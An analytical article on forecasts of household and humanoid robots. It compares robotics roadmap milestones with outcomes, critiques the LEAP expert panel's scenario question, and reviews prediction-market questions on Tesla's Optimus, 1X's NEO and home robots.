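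Chinese companies met the production goal by building thousands of humanoids in 2025. Whether they achieved "breakthroughs" depends on how the word is defined. A government can also meet a production goal more easily than a goal for what robots can do, since it can subsidize factories and buy robots itself. Many of the early machines went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, where they didn't have to do useful work. The goal for 2027 is more demanding, because companies will keep humanoids on a production line only if the machines are worth what they cost.

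### Milestones that are now due

The table scores the dated goals for robot hands, home robots, vehicles and humanoids. "US" refers to the American roadmaps. The outcomes are judgements because most of the goals lack a precise test.

| Goal | Date set | Date due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robots find their way around and move a limited set of objects (US) | 2013 | 2018 | Met |
| Simple hands grasp robustly (US) | 2013 | 2018 | Met only for familiar objects |
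| Cars drive in any modern town with clear roads, about as safely as people (US) | 2013 | 2018 | Missed |
| Hands with ten or more joints manage limited dexterous manipulation (US) | 2013 | 2023 | Met in the laboratory |
| Robots work reliably across several floors, using stairs (US) | 2013 | 2023 | Missed |
| A robot learns to prepare meals in an ordinary home (US) | 2013 | 2023 | Missed for complete meals |
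| Robots with arms are safe in every kind of home (US) | 2013 | 2023 | Missed |
| Cars drive in any city and on unpaved roads, as safely as the average car (US) | 2013 | 2023 | Missed |
| Cheap grippers pick unfamiliar, rigid, flat-sided objects from cluttered bins almost as reliably as people (US) | 2020 | 2025 | Met |
| Simple hands with touch sensors change their grip without putting the object down (US) | 2020 | 2025 | Probably met in the laboratory |
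| A legged robot survives a three-foot fall, walks for five hours and crosses a campus on its own (US) | 2020 | 2025 | Partly met |
| Humanoids are in mass production (China) | 2023 | 2025 | Met |

The clearest success is picking from bins, which robots now do commercially in warehouses. The goal for hands with ten or more joints has been met only on a generous reading. In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube without putting it down, but it succeeded in just 20% of physical trials.

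The goals that robots met were for laboratories, warehouses and factories, where engineers control the surroundings, while those they clearly missed were for ordinary homes, streets and buildings. Robot cooking was still in early research in 2026, three years after the target date for demonstrating meal preparation. Home robots with arms had only reached preorders and trials, and Figure's humanoids still could not reliably tidy even one floor.

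Driverless cars show that experts can misjudge a goal even when it is nearly due. In 2016 Christensen thought self-driving cars were progressing faster than expected, but the early progress had come in the places that suited the technology best. The goal of driving in any modern town fell due in 2018, and no car could do it. As the Computing Community Consortium's contributors observed, the leading companies' cars in 2020 still navigated by matching sensor data to maps prepared in advance, so they could not drive in a town that nobody had mapped.

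Some goals look precise but are impossible to score. In 2013 the contributors wanted companies to be able to set up "basic assembly line operations" for a new product in under 24 hours by 2018, in one eight-hour shift by 2023 and in one hour by 2028. Whether a company meets these targets depends on the product, since it could reach all three today with a simple enough one but might reach none of them with a car.

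### Do roadmaps exist to win funding?

Sceptics can object that the dates in roadmaps are advertising, and the history of the American roadmaps supports this objection. *Update on CCC Robotics* (McCallum, 2009) reports that in February 2009, three months before the official presentation, the organizers were already taking selected parts of the roadmap to research agencies and setting up a congressional caucus on robotics. The Computing Research Association recorded that the speakers who presented the findings to that caucus in May included people from three robot companies. The caucus also welcomed the 2013 edition, and Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013) credited the first edition with inspiring the government's first coherent strategy for funding robotics research. The European roadmap of 2015 was part of a call for funding applications.

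The broadest predictions in the roadmaps also look like sales talk. The 2013 roadmap predicted that robots would become as common as computers "over the next decades". The 2024 roadmap, published after the National Robotics Initiative had ended, called this likely "within the next decade", but said it would not happen in the United States as things stood and recommended that the government make robotics a priority again. It gave little evidence for the shorter period, which makes its case for funding more urgent.

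But a research group that asks for funding has to show that a problem is unsolved as well as solvable. This may be why the roadmaps are frank about present weaknesses, as in the comparison with a one-year-old's grasp. The contributors also invite others to check their work. *Next Generation Robotics*, a 2016 paper by people involved in the roadmaps, presents them as a way to measure progress in the field.

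A stronger defence of roadmaps is that they contain technical detail that surveys lack. Most of the AI researchers who gave dates for a laundry robot had probably never built a robot hand, but some of the roadmap contributors had. They named the missing parts, such as dense touch sensors and hands that can run for thousands of hours without repair. If robots miss a goal, an engineer can use that list to see which part is late, but can't learn this from a missed survey date.

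A technically detailed goal can still lack a clear test. In 2014, a year after the American roadmap set its goals for dexterous hands, Falco, Marvel and Messina of the US standards institute NIST pointed out in *A Roadmap to Progress Measurement Science in Robot Dexterity and Manipulation* that robotics had no formal definition of dexterity and no agreed way to measure it. Without such a measure, people can argue indefinitely about whether a grasp is "robust". The researchers suggested borrowing from medicine, where a standard procedure rates artificial hands by a patient's speed and success on 26 tasks.

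The surveys set milestones that were easier to test. Grace and colleagues asked about a machine that folds clothes as well and as fast as the median shop employee, and anyone with a stopwatch and a pile of shirts could test one. The 2020 roadmap came closer to that standard in its goals for grasping. Its contributors proposed to judge grippers by rate, reliability and range of objects, with a target rate of about 500 grasps an hour, the pace of a human packer. They specified rigid objects with flat faces for the 2025 goal, and excluded earphones even from the 2035 goal because of their awkward shape.

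## Robots in the expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The American roadmaps, written by engineers who knew a lot about robot hands, gave dates without probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities, though mostly from people with less knowledge of robot hands. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month. Most of the questions have written rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. It plans to run the panel for at least three years, long enough to see whose short-term forecasts come true and how individuals change their minds.

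*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts in its first three waves: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly in a geopolitical tournament run for US intelligence. The institute also surveyed 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

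The panel has no separate group for roboticists. The institute recruited computer scientists mainly from highly cited AI authors and people who wrote top-rated papers at machine-learning conferences, so the panel probably has the same shortage of robotics experience as the surveys by Katja Grace's team. Employees of leading AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for this and similar imbalances, which hardly changed the main results.

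The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions that one wave before April 2026 covered robotics. Robots also appear in two questions from the first wave, one about driverless taxis and one about three scenarios for 2030.

### Driverless taxis

The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. The experts gave a range as well as a median, and the institute combined all their answers into one distribution, whose middle half runs from about 7% of trips to 46%.

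A distribution this wide can mean that individuals are unsure or that they disagree with each other. The two sources of variation add up:

Total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

Suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, while another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15. The average of their variances is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, which adds 100. The experts' own uncertainty therefore accounts for 125 of the total variance of 225, or 56%. For driverless taxis in 2030 the figure was 53%, so about half of the variance would remain even if all the experts agreed on a central estimate.

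This is the easiest of the panel's early questions about physical machines to check, but it provides little evidence about household robots. It measures how many rides people take, which depends on regulators and prices as well as on what the cars can do, and a taxi doesn't have to handle objects.

### What robots do in the three scenarios

For the scenario question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reproduce the moderate and rapid descriptions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) quotes the slow one in full.

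| Scenario | Robots in homes | Robots in advanced factories | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people, in a consistent environment and with occasional human guidance | Do specific, repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability | Cannot yet drive everywhere a person can |
| Moderate | Do the same chores in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without guidance | Switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming | Drive anywhere a human driver can |
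| Rapid | Make the local hot drink and wash up in any home in the world, and fix plumbing problems that come up on the way, faster and more reliably than most people | Do the full range of tasks that need the highest dexterity | Are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |

The descriptions concern what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. A system must also do a task cheaply and reliably, which the institute normally took to mean as reliably as a professional. These conditions fit software better than robots. "Cheaply" means that the computing costs no more than a person's salary for the same time. The price of the robot doesn't count, so a machine too expensive for almost any household could satisfy the definition. The reliability condition is also hard to reconcile with the slow scenario, whose home robots still need occasional help.

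A larger problem is that each scenario combines robots with research, programming, novels and music, and robots take up only a small part of the text. A respondent who expects rapid progress in software but slow progress in robots has to decide which matters more. The institute recognized that progress might be uneven and asked respondents to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum".

Progress has been uneven. In 2026 AI systems solved difficult research problems in mathematics, while home robots still failed to tidy a living room in many of Figure's trials. By 2030 panelists could reasonably choose the "rapid" scenario because of what AI has done in mathematics and programming, even if robots still match the slow one.

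### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than how likely each scenario was. It plans to hold that vote in December 2030 and score the forecasts against it. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

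Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario. Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%.

A fuller explanation came from a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The argument can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it even if it is not. The expected share is then

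s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Two forecasters can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. A forecaster who puts rapid progress at 10%, a at 85% and b at 16% should answer 23%, and so should one who puts them at 25%, 80% and 4%.

The best answer to the institute's question depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute penalizes squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If it penalized absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, and the first forecaster should answer 16%. Probably few respondents worked this out. The question and its scenarios take up more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some answers are therefore probably forecasts of the vote and others probabilities of the scenario, and nobody knows how many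 there are of each.

By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report. In the new text, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say" AI progress most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, according to comments under the post.

The institute's researchers defended the question itself, arguing that a vote can be counted, but a direct question about progress could not be scored because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of them, added that even an expert who will always call progress rapid can usefully forecast what other experts will say, and that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that last point but proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and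 adding separate questions about the vote that could be scored, which would have been better. The corrected report accurately describes what the institute asked, but it cannot show what each respondent meant.

### How slow is the slow scenario?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Someone who expects AI to stagnate, with no useful home robots by 2030, must choose "slow" because there is no lower option. The concern is that respondents then treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen and give higher forecasts than they would if asked about it alone.

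To show that its robots are too advanced for a minimum, Bouchard cited three figures in a comment on titotal's post:

- Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot.
- Lehdonvirta's panel expected 47% of dishwashing time to be automatable by 2030 or 2031.
- Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, whom Bouchard describes as very optimistic about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until roughly 2035.

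All of these differ from the slow scenario in important ways. The Metaculus question has many more requirements. The 47% is a share of time, not the date of an event, and Jonas was describing a robot for chores in general. The scenario requires only that robots in some homes can make coffee and handle a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Epoch AI's low rating of kitchen cleaning in February 2026 suggests that such robots did not yet exist, but Figure's humanoid had already loaded a dishwasher, and nearly five years remained until the end of 2030. Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's abilities by then at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate covers the software as well as the robots, and it looks far too low for the robots.

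The objection about the missing option is stronger. One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity under Bouchard's post, said that "best matching" lets respondents choose "slow" for anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But this doesn't show that the wording had no effect. Bouchard pointed to the gap of nearly seventy years between the "tasks" and "occupations" questions in the AI researcher surveys. In the institute's own 2023 survey, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was also 5% when people answered in percentages but 1 in 15 million when they answered as odds. The author replied that very small probabilities are a special problem. That is a fair point, since few people would give a dishwasher robot such a small probability. The institute could measure the effect of the missing option by giving half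 the panel a lowest scenario in which AI hardly advances. The author said that tests of wording were under way.

### Economic forecasts that assume capable robots

The institute's researchers used similar scenarios again in March 2026, this time asking respondents directly how probable each one was. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each respondent then made forecasts for the US economy, both overall and assuming that a given scenario had happened.

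On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious, giving slow progress a 45% chance, according to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a participating superforecaster.

The economists' 61.4% should not be quoted as a forecast about household robots, because they were probably thinking mainly of software, as the instruction to choose the best overall match allowed. Taken literally, the figure would mean they thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2030 robots would do the dishes as quickly as people and robotaxis would drive anywhere a person can. Few other groups of forecasters have been so optimistic about robots.

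The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more informative, because there the respondents had to assume robots that could help in any home or factory in the world. Economists still expected ordinary-looking growth:

| Measure | Without assuming a scenario | Under the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of US GDP | 2.5% | 3.5% by 2050 |
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62% in 2026) | Small decline, in line with an ageing population | 55% by 2050 |

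Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to 55%, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. More than half of American adults would still be in the labour force two decades after machines had surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks. For their overall forecasts, economists cited businesses' usual slowness to adopt new technology, possible shortages of infrastructure, and government responses. Similar reasons could explain their caution here.

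Bayesian Investor considered this far too low and had forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The argument is that a shortage of workers normally limits growth, and machines that can do human work would remove that limit. Output could then grow about as fast as factories can build robots, which is well over 20% a year according to the post. The argument depends heavily on robots, because software alone cannot build houses or care for patients. It also assumes that robots will soon be cheap enough to buy in enormous numbers, but the scenarios do not specify hardware prices.

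Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed much more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Disagreement about the scenarios accounted for 0.3% of the variation in forecasts of 2030 growth, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Some of that 16.1% may be disagreement about robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario could have had different abilities in mind. One may have pictured a robot in every factory, and the other excellent software and a few clumsy machines. Separate scenarios for software and robots would have shown how much of the expected growth depends on physical work.

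The sample of AI company staff was also small. The researchers listed 2,209 industry professionals before removing duplicates, and 30 took part. Bayesian Investor suspects that those who expected the largest effects were too busy to answer.

### An AGI date without physical work

In the panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined without requiring any physical ability. An AGI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

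Respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and then gave a date assuming this happened. This question is also about a vote, but it avoids the earlier confusion because a majority either agrees or doesn't.

The median expert gave the milestone an 80% probability. If it happens, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% probability, with a median date of 2047.

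These dates are conditional, so multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance of AGI, which is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The panel's conditional median is three years later than the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence in Grace's 2023 survey, even though Grace's definition includes physical work and so ought to be harder to satisfy. The respondents and conditions were different, so the comparison cannot show how much time physical work adds.

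The experts may be too cautious about software. In the same wave, they forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Polls of people who work with robots

Polls in the robotics industry reach some of the people missing from the panel, but two recent ones are much less careful.

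Cathay Innovation's *Robotics & Physical AI 2026 Sentiment Survey* (2026) covered 135 investors, founders, engineers, operators and academics. Their median optimism about the market over the next five years was 5 out of 5. Cathay Innovation invests in technology companies, and many of the respondents have money or careers at stake in robotics. An engineer can also be very optimistic about warehouse robot sales while expecting little from robots in homes.

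The engineering association IEEE asked technology leaders in six countries about humanoid robots in the workplace. According to The Robot Report, 77% agreed that the robots' novelty can make work more fun but that over time they will become like commonplace co-workers. The statement combines two opinions, so respondents who held only one of them could not answer accurately. It also gives no date for the change, and technology leaders may not know much about robots.

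## Household and humanoid robot questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus or Manifold, two websites that collect predictions about thousands of future events. Both display a regularly updated combined forecast for each question, so readers can follow opinion from month to month instead of waiting years for the next survey. Most of the robot questions have written resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. The main weakness is that many questions about robots alone have only a few dozen participants. By comparison, about 1,800 people have forecast a Metaculus question on AGI that includes a robot assembling a model car, according to Longterm Wiki.

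### How each site produces a number

Metaculus users answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and questions about a date or quantity with a probability curve. They stake no money and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their answers into a Community Prediction, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate. For yes-or-no questions, this is normally a median weighted toward recent forecasts, so a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Metaculus also has a smaller group of professional forecasters, who have been more accurate than the crowd.

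Manifold is a market in play money, called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, and a NO share pays one if it does not. Anyone who thinks an event is more likely than its price suggests can expect to gain by buying YES. An automated pool of shares sets the price. In the simplest version of the rule, a pool with y YES shares and n NO shares gives the probability

P = n / (y + n)

and each trade leaves the product y × n unchanged. Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, which means a price of 50%, and someone bets 50 mana on YES. The site turns the 50 mana into 50 new shares of each kind and adds them to the pool. The buyer then takes out YES shares until the product is back to 10,000, which leaves 150 NO shares and 66.7 YES shares. The price is now 69%. In a pool with 10,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would have moved the price by a quarter of a percentage point.

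Prices in small markets can be inconsistent with each other. In the group of markets around Manifold's *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, traders gave an 87% chance that companies would build 10,000 humanoids before 2028, but only an 84% chance that they would do so before 2029. A later deadline cannot make the event less likely. A trader could have bought YES for 2029 at 0.84 mana and NO for 2028 at 0.13, and at least one of the two shares would have paid a full mana. The guaranteed profit was only about 3%, so traders had little reason to correct the prices.

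Distant deadlines make this worse. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance and buys at 50% expects to gain 20%, but over four years that is less than 5% a year, and the mana could have gone into bets that pay out next month. Metaculus users don't stake anything, but they can forget to update old forecasts. By autumn 2025, 219 of them had forecast when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO. The median date was March 2027, and the lower quartile was April 2025, which had already passed. Many forecasters had probably not updated their forecasts, though some may have thought that a robot had already succeeded without anyone noticing.

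Manifold claims on the page for its market *Robot Childcare by end of 2030?* that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That average covers every subject on the site, and few robot markets with deadlines around 2030 have ended, so it is weak evidence that forecasts in those markets are accurate.

### A reliable household robot before 2030

The best-attended of the household questions is Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed…*, with 640 traders in December 2025. It resolves as yes if, before January 1, 2030, someone anywhere in the world has developed a robot that meets all of these conditions:

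- It finds its way around a variety of homes, including stairs, pets and different floors, and handles fragile objects safely.
- It does at least five of six complete chores: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and basic pet care.
- It follows instructions and adapts to the habits of a household.
- It works at least as well as most people, in at most five times the time, and recognizes dangers such as fire risks.
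- It fails no more than 5% of the time, where a failure is an error that a person would have to fix.
- Independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies document its work in real homes.

Requiring five out of six chores is strict because the robot can skip only one. A robot that cannot cook would still have to repot plants and groom pets. Laundry includes ironing and putting clothes away as well as folding. The rules are otherwise generous, since they set no maximum price and do not explicitly require the robot to be on sale, so one extremely expensive model could be enough. The market's creator decides the outcome and may consult experts.

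The market's probability was around 40% in August 2024 and had reached 67% by January 2025, when Manifold listed 560 traders. It fell to 52% by July, stood at 53% in November and ended the year at 49%.

Some decline is normal when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened. Suppose traders in January 2025 expected a 20% chance of success in each remaining year. The chance over five years is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which matches the price. After a year without such a robot, the chance over the remaining four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. On that assumption, the passage of time accounts for 8 points of the 18-point fall. It would account for less if traders had expected success to come mostly near the end of the period. When someone asked why the price had not risen over the year, another trader answered that timelines had lengthened in general.

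An optimist in the comments argued that software is the only bottleneck, because a person steering a robot remotely can already do nearly all of the chores. A sceptic replied that robots stop working because of dirty sensors, worn gripper surfaces and damaged cables, and that a kitchen adds grease in the air. The sceptic argued that nobody has yet built a home device with even three motorized joints in a row that is as dependable as an ordinary appliance. Dependability matters under the rules because a robot can do a chore perfectly in a video and still need too many repairs to satisfy a household. Other traders expected companies to supply factories first, because a robot's work is worth more there.

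Evidence from 2026 suggests that a 50% probability was too high. Figure's humanoids succeeded in 56% of tidying trials in homes they had not seen, while the market requires 95%. They took five minutes on four towels, which would be fast enough for the market only if a person needed at least a minute for the same task. Epoch AI still placed cooking at the earliest stage of its scale. However, robots can improve a lot in the three years that remain.

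Metaculus forecasters were already more cautious than Manifold traders in autumn 2025. Fifty-three of them gave a median date of August 2032 for "a reliable and general household robot", with quartiles of April 2029 and June 2038. Linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median gives about a 30% chance before 2030, more than 20 percentage points below Manifold's probability at the time. Differences in the resolution rules may explain part of the gap, but the two question titles describe almost the same machine.

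### A robot under $20,000 that learns from video

The forecast for Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* moved in the opposite direction. The robot must be able to learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000.

| Date | Reliable household robot before 2030 (Manifold) | Video-learning robot under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|
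| January 2025 | 67%, 560 traders | – |
| July 2025 | 52%, 599 traders | – |
| September 2025 | – | 48%, 52 forecasters |
| October 2025 | – | 45%, 71 forecasters |
| November 2025 | 53%, 636 traders | – |
| December 2025 | 49%, 640 traders | – |
| July 2026 | – | 74%, 112 forecasters |

Companies had almost met the price condition before most of these forecasts. *Humanoid Robots* (USCC, 2024), a report from a US congressional commission on China, mentions that Unitree had announced a humanoid, the G1, at $16,000. It could carry only two to three kilograms. 1X's NEO costs exactly $20,000, so it narrowly misses the question's price condition. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that NEO moves slowly and still needs help. Weave has since offered Isaac 1 for $7,999. The main uncertainty is whether a robot this cheap can learn from video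 and whether it counts as general-purpose.

Progress in robot learning can raise the Metaculus forecast without much affecting Manifold's. Forecasters listed Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, among the reasons for a higher probability, along with Chinese mass production and shared datasets of recorded movement. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher from a video but drops every fifth plate might satisfy the title of the Metaculus question, though it would fail Manifold's reliability test. Cheaper robots don't affect the Manifold forecast, because its rules have no price limit. Forecasters also listed uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason for a higher probability, so some of the 74% may reflect an expectation of a lenient ruling.

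Manifold's price fell between January and July 2025 and changed little after that, while the Metaculus forecast rose in 2026. Both were roughly flat in the autumn of 2025, when figures are available for both. The opposite movements could partly reflect different periods, with pessimism in early 2025 and optimism in 2026. The number of Metaculus forecasters also grew by more than half between October and July, and the newcomers may have been more optimistic than the existing forecasters.

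### Millions of humanoids in homes

Metaculus users have also forecast how many humanoids companies will sell in total worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. In November 2024, 17 people gave a median of 4.7 million on *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally…* (2024). The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million. In October 2025, the estimate was 3.5 million, with 23 forecasters.

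The two figures come from separate postings of the question, and the change is small compared with the uncertainty in 2024, so the fall may not reflect growing caution. Metaculus also mistakenly scheduled one posting to resolve at the end of 2024 and the other at the end of 2029, although the period for counting sales runs to the end of 2030.

Both estimates look high next to a forecast for humanoids of every kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow by a constant percentage each year, they add up to about 2.4 million over the five years. The Metaculus forecasters expected households alone to buy about a million more than this total for all customers. The Fortune article places the household humanoid in the 2040s and cites a projection that warehousing, car making and other manufacturing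 will account for 72% of installations by 2027. If a quarter of the 2.4 million went to homes, households would have about 600,000.

In June 2025, Manifold traders gave a 74% chance that companies would build a total of 100,000 humanoids before 2028 and a 20% chance that they would build a million (*Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*). Only two-legged robots with hands that can grip objects count. By Bank of America's figures, shipments would exceed 100,000 during 2027, but those figures may include robots without suitable hands. Seventeen traders gave a 79% chance of a million before 2033 (*Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*), which is consistent with the bank's projected growth.

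Factories limit how quickly any of these numbers can rise. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that companies can copy software but have to build each robot. Money may be less of a problem, since in December 2026, 31 Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

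### Jobs for labourers and movers

A related Metaculus forecast, *Laborers and Movers*, covers changes in employment from 2025 to 2027, 2030 and 2035 among people who load trucks and move stock by hand. Three professional forecasters who explained their reasoning there disagreed mainly about timing.

Nathan Metzger thought it nearly inevitable that several companies would be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considered humanoids still experimental because they use a lot of energy, cost too much, move slowly, and have immature perception and dexterity. He saw almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Yann Rivière, who also worked on Epoch AI's ratings and its production report, added that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a very large number of robots.

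A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does roughly one person's work. If all 2.4 million humanoids that Bank of America's figures show shipping by the end of 2030 went into this occupation, they could replace about a third of those 7 million workers. Fixed arms and wheeled machines, which are further ahead than humanoids in warehouses, would add to that. Even if Metzger is right that products will go on sale before 2030, employment could still fall very little by then. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to robots, such as a recession.

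### Tesla's thousand robots

The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots…* defines mass production as producing at least 1,000 humanoids of the same model before January 1, 2028. The robots must be able to walk, pick up objects and carry them, and AI rather than a person must control them. They can all stay inside Tesla's factories, so Tesla does not need to sell any.

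In June 2025, the median of 151 forecasts was 10%. The mean was higher, at 24%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. One commenter had entered 1% and another 99.9%. The second commenter relied on a statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that at least a thousand robots would be doing useful work in Tesla's factory in 2025. Others replied that Musk often misses dates, sometimes by more than two years.

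The forecast rose from 8% in September to 18% in October and 33% by the end of October, when Metaculus showed a rise of 15 points in one week. The number of forecasters rose only from 161 to 162 in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from existing forecasters changing their forecasts, with the most recent ones counting for more.

In October 2025, 161 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers…* (2024) gave a median date of May 2029 for when US consumers can get a Tesla robot, with quartiles of July 2027 and June 2033.

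### Real-money markets on Optimus

The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on whether Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will go on sale by the end of 2026. Each contract pays $1 if the trader is right, so a YES price of 16 cents corresponds to a probability of about 16%.

Kalshi's rule, as reproduced in Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, requires "Tesla Optimus (or another humanoid robot)" to be on sale to the general public, with Tesla as the source for verifying the outcome. Octagon AI, a market-analysis site, says preorders count. The words in brackets could literally include NEO, which 1X had offered for preorder since October 2025. Traders evidently did not read them that way, since they priced the event at 16% to 17% in June 2026.

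Polymarket's rules for a Tesla Optimus release are more careful. The robot must be for consumers, and Tesla must offer it through an official channel with a live checkout or a paid deposit. Factory use, tests with business partners and free waiting lists do not count, according to Accrue's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?*. On April 27, 2026, Struct listed the price at 17% for a release by the end of December and 4.1% for one by the end of June. By June 3, those prices had fallen to 15% and 1.4%, according to ClearMarket's *Will Tesla release Optimus by June 30, 2026?*.

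Kalshi and Polymarket agree closely, which is reassuring, but neither market was large. Octagon AI counted 4,567 Kalshi contracts, and 104 people traded about $6,000 in Polymarket's December contract. In markets of that size, someone with excellent information about Tesla's plans could earn little by trading on it.

The magazine Asterisk lists holding business leaders to account among the possible uses of prediction markets. The Kalshi price partly illustrates this use. It fell from 24% to 14% on January 22, 2026, which Octagon AI attributes to Musk's statement in Davos that a wide public release would not happen until late 2027. Traders already doubted that a release would happen in 2026, but they still learned something important from Musk, whose claims the market was supposed to check.

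### NEO and its competitors

The markets on NEO are smaller still. Manifold's *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes…* required one delivery to a private home by June 30, 2026. In April it had five traders and a price of 9%. One trader put the chance at about 3%, because 1X planned to start deliveries in the second half of the year. The market's creator had wrongly described mid-2026 as the company's promised date.

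In another market, Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots…*, the robots must do at least five of fifteen household tasks, from brewing tea to changing a toddler's nappy, without a person controlling them remotely. The creator ruled out the first version of NEO because of the ban on remote control. With 16 traders, 1X led at 21%, ahead of Tesla at 13% and Figure and Unitree at 12% each. The market is cancelled if no company succeeds by the end of 2050, so the prices only compare the companies' chances if one does, and do not measure how soon such a robot will arrive.

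### Nappies, houses and human likeness

Some Metaculus questions concern much harder abilities. One is about when a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's nappy without help will be on public sale. In October 2024, the median forecast from 17 people was June 2040, with quartiles of 2033 and 2060. About a year later, with only one more forecaster, the median on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale…* (2024) was July 2041. The late date may reflect worries about safety rules and liability as much as the difficulty of the task.

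In Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created…* (2023), the median forecast for a humanoid that the general public cannot tell from a person moved from 2050 in December 2024 to 2056 in September 2025. The quartiles in 2024 were 2037 and 2073, so the six-year change is again small compared with the spread.

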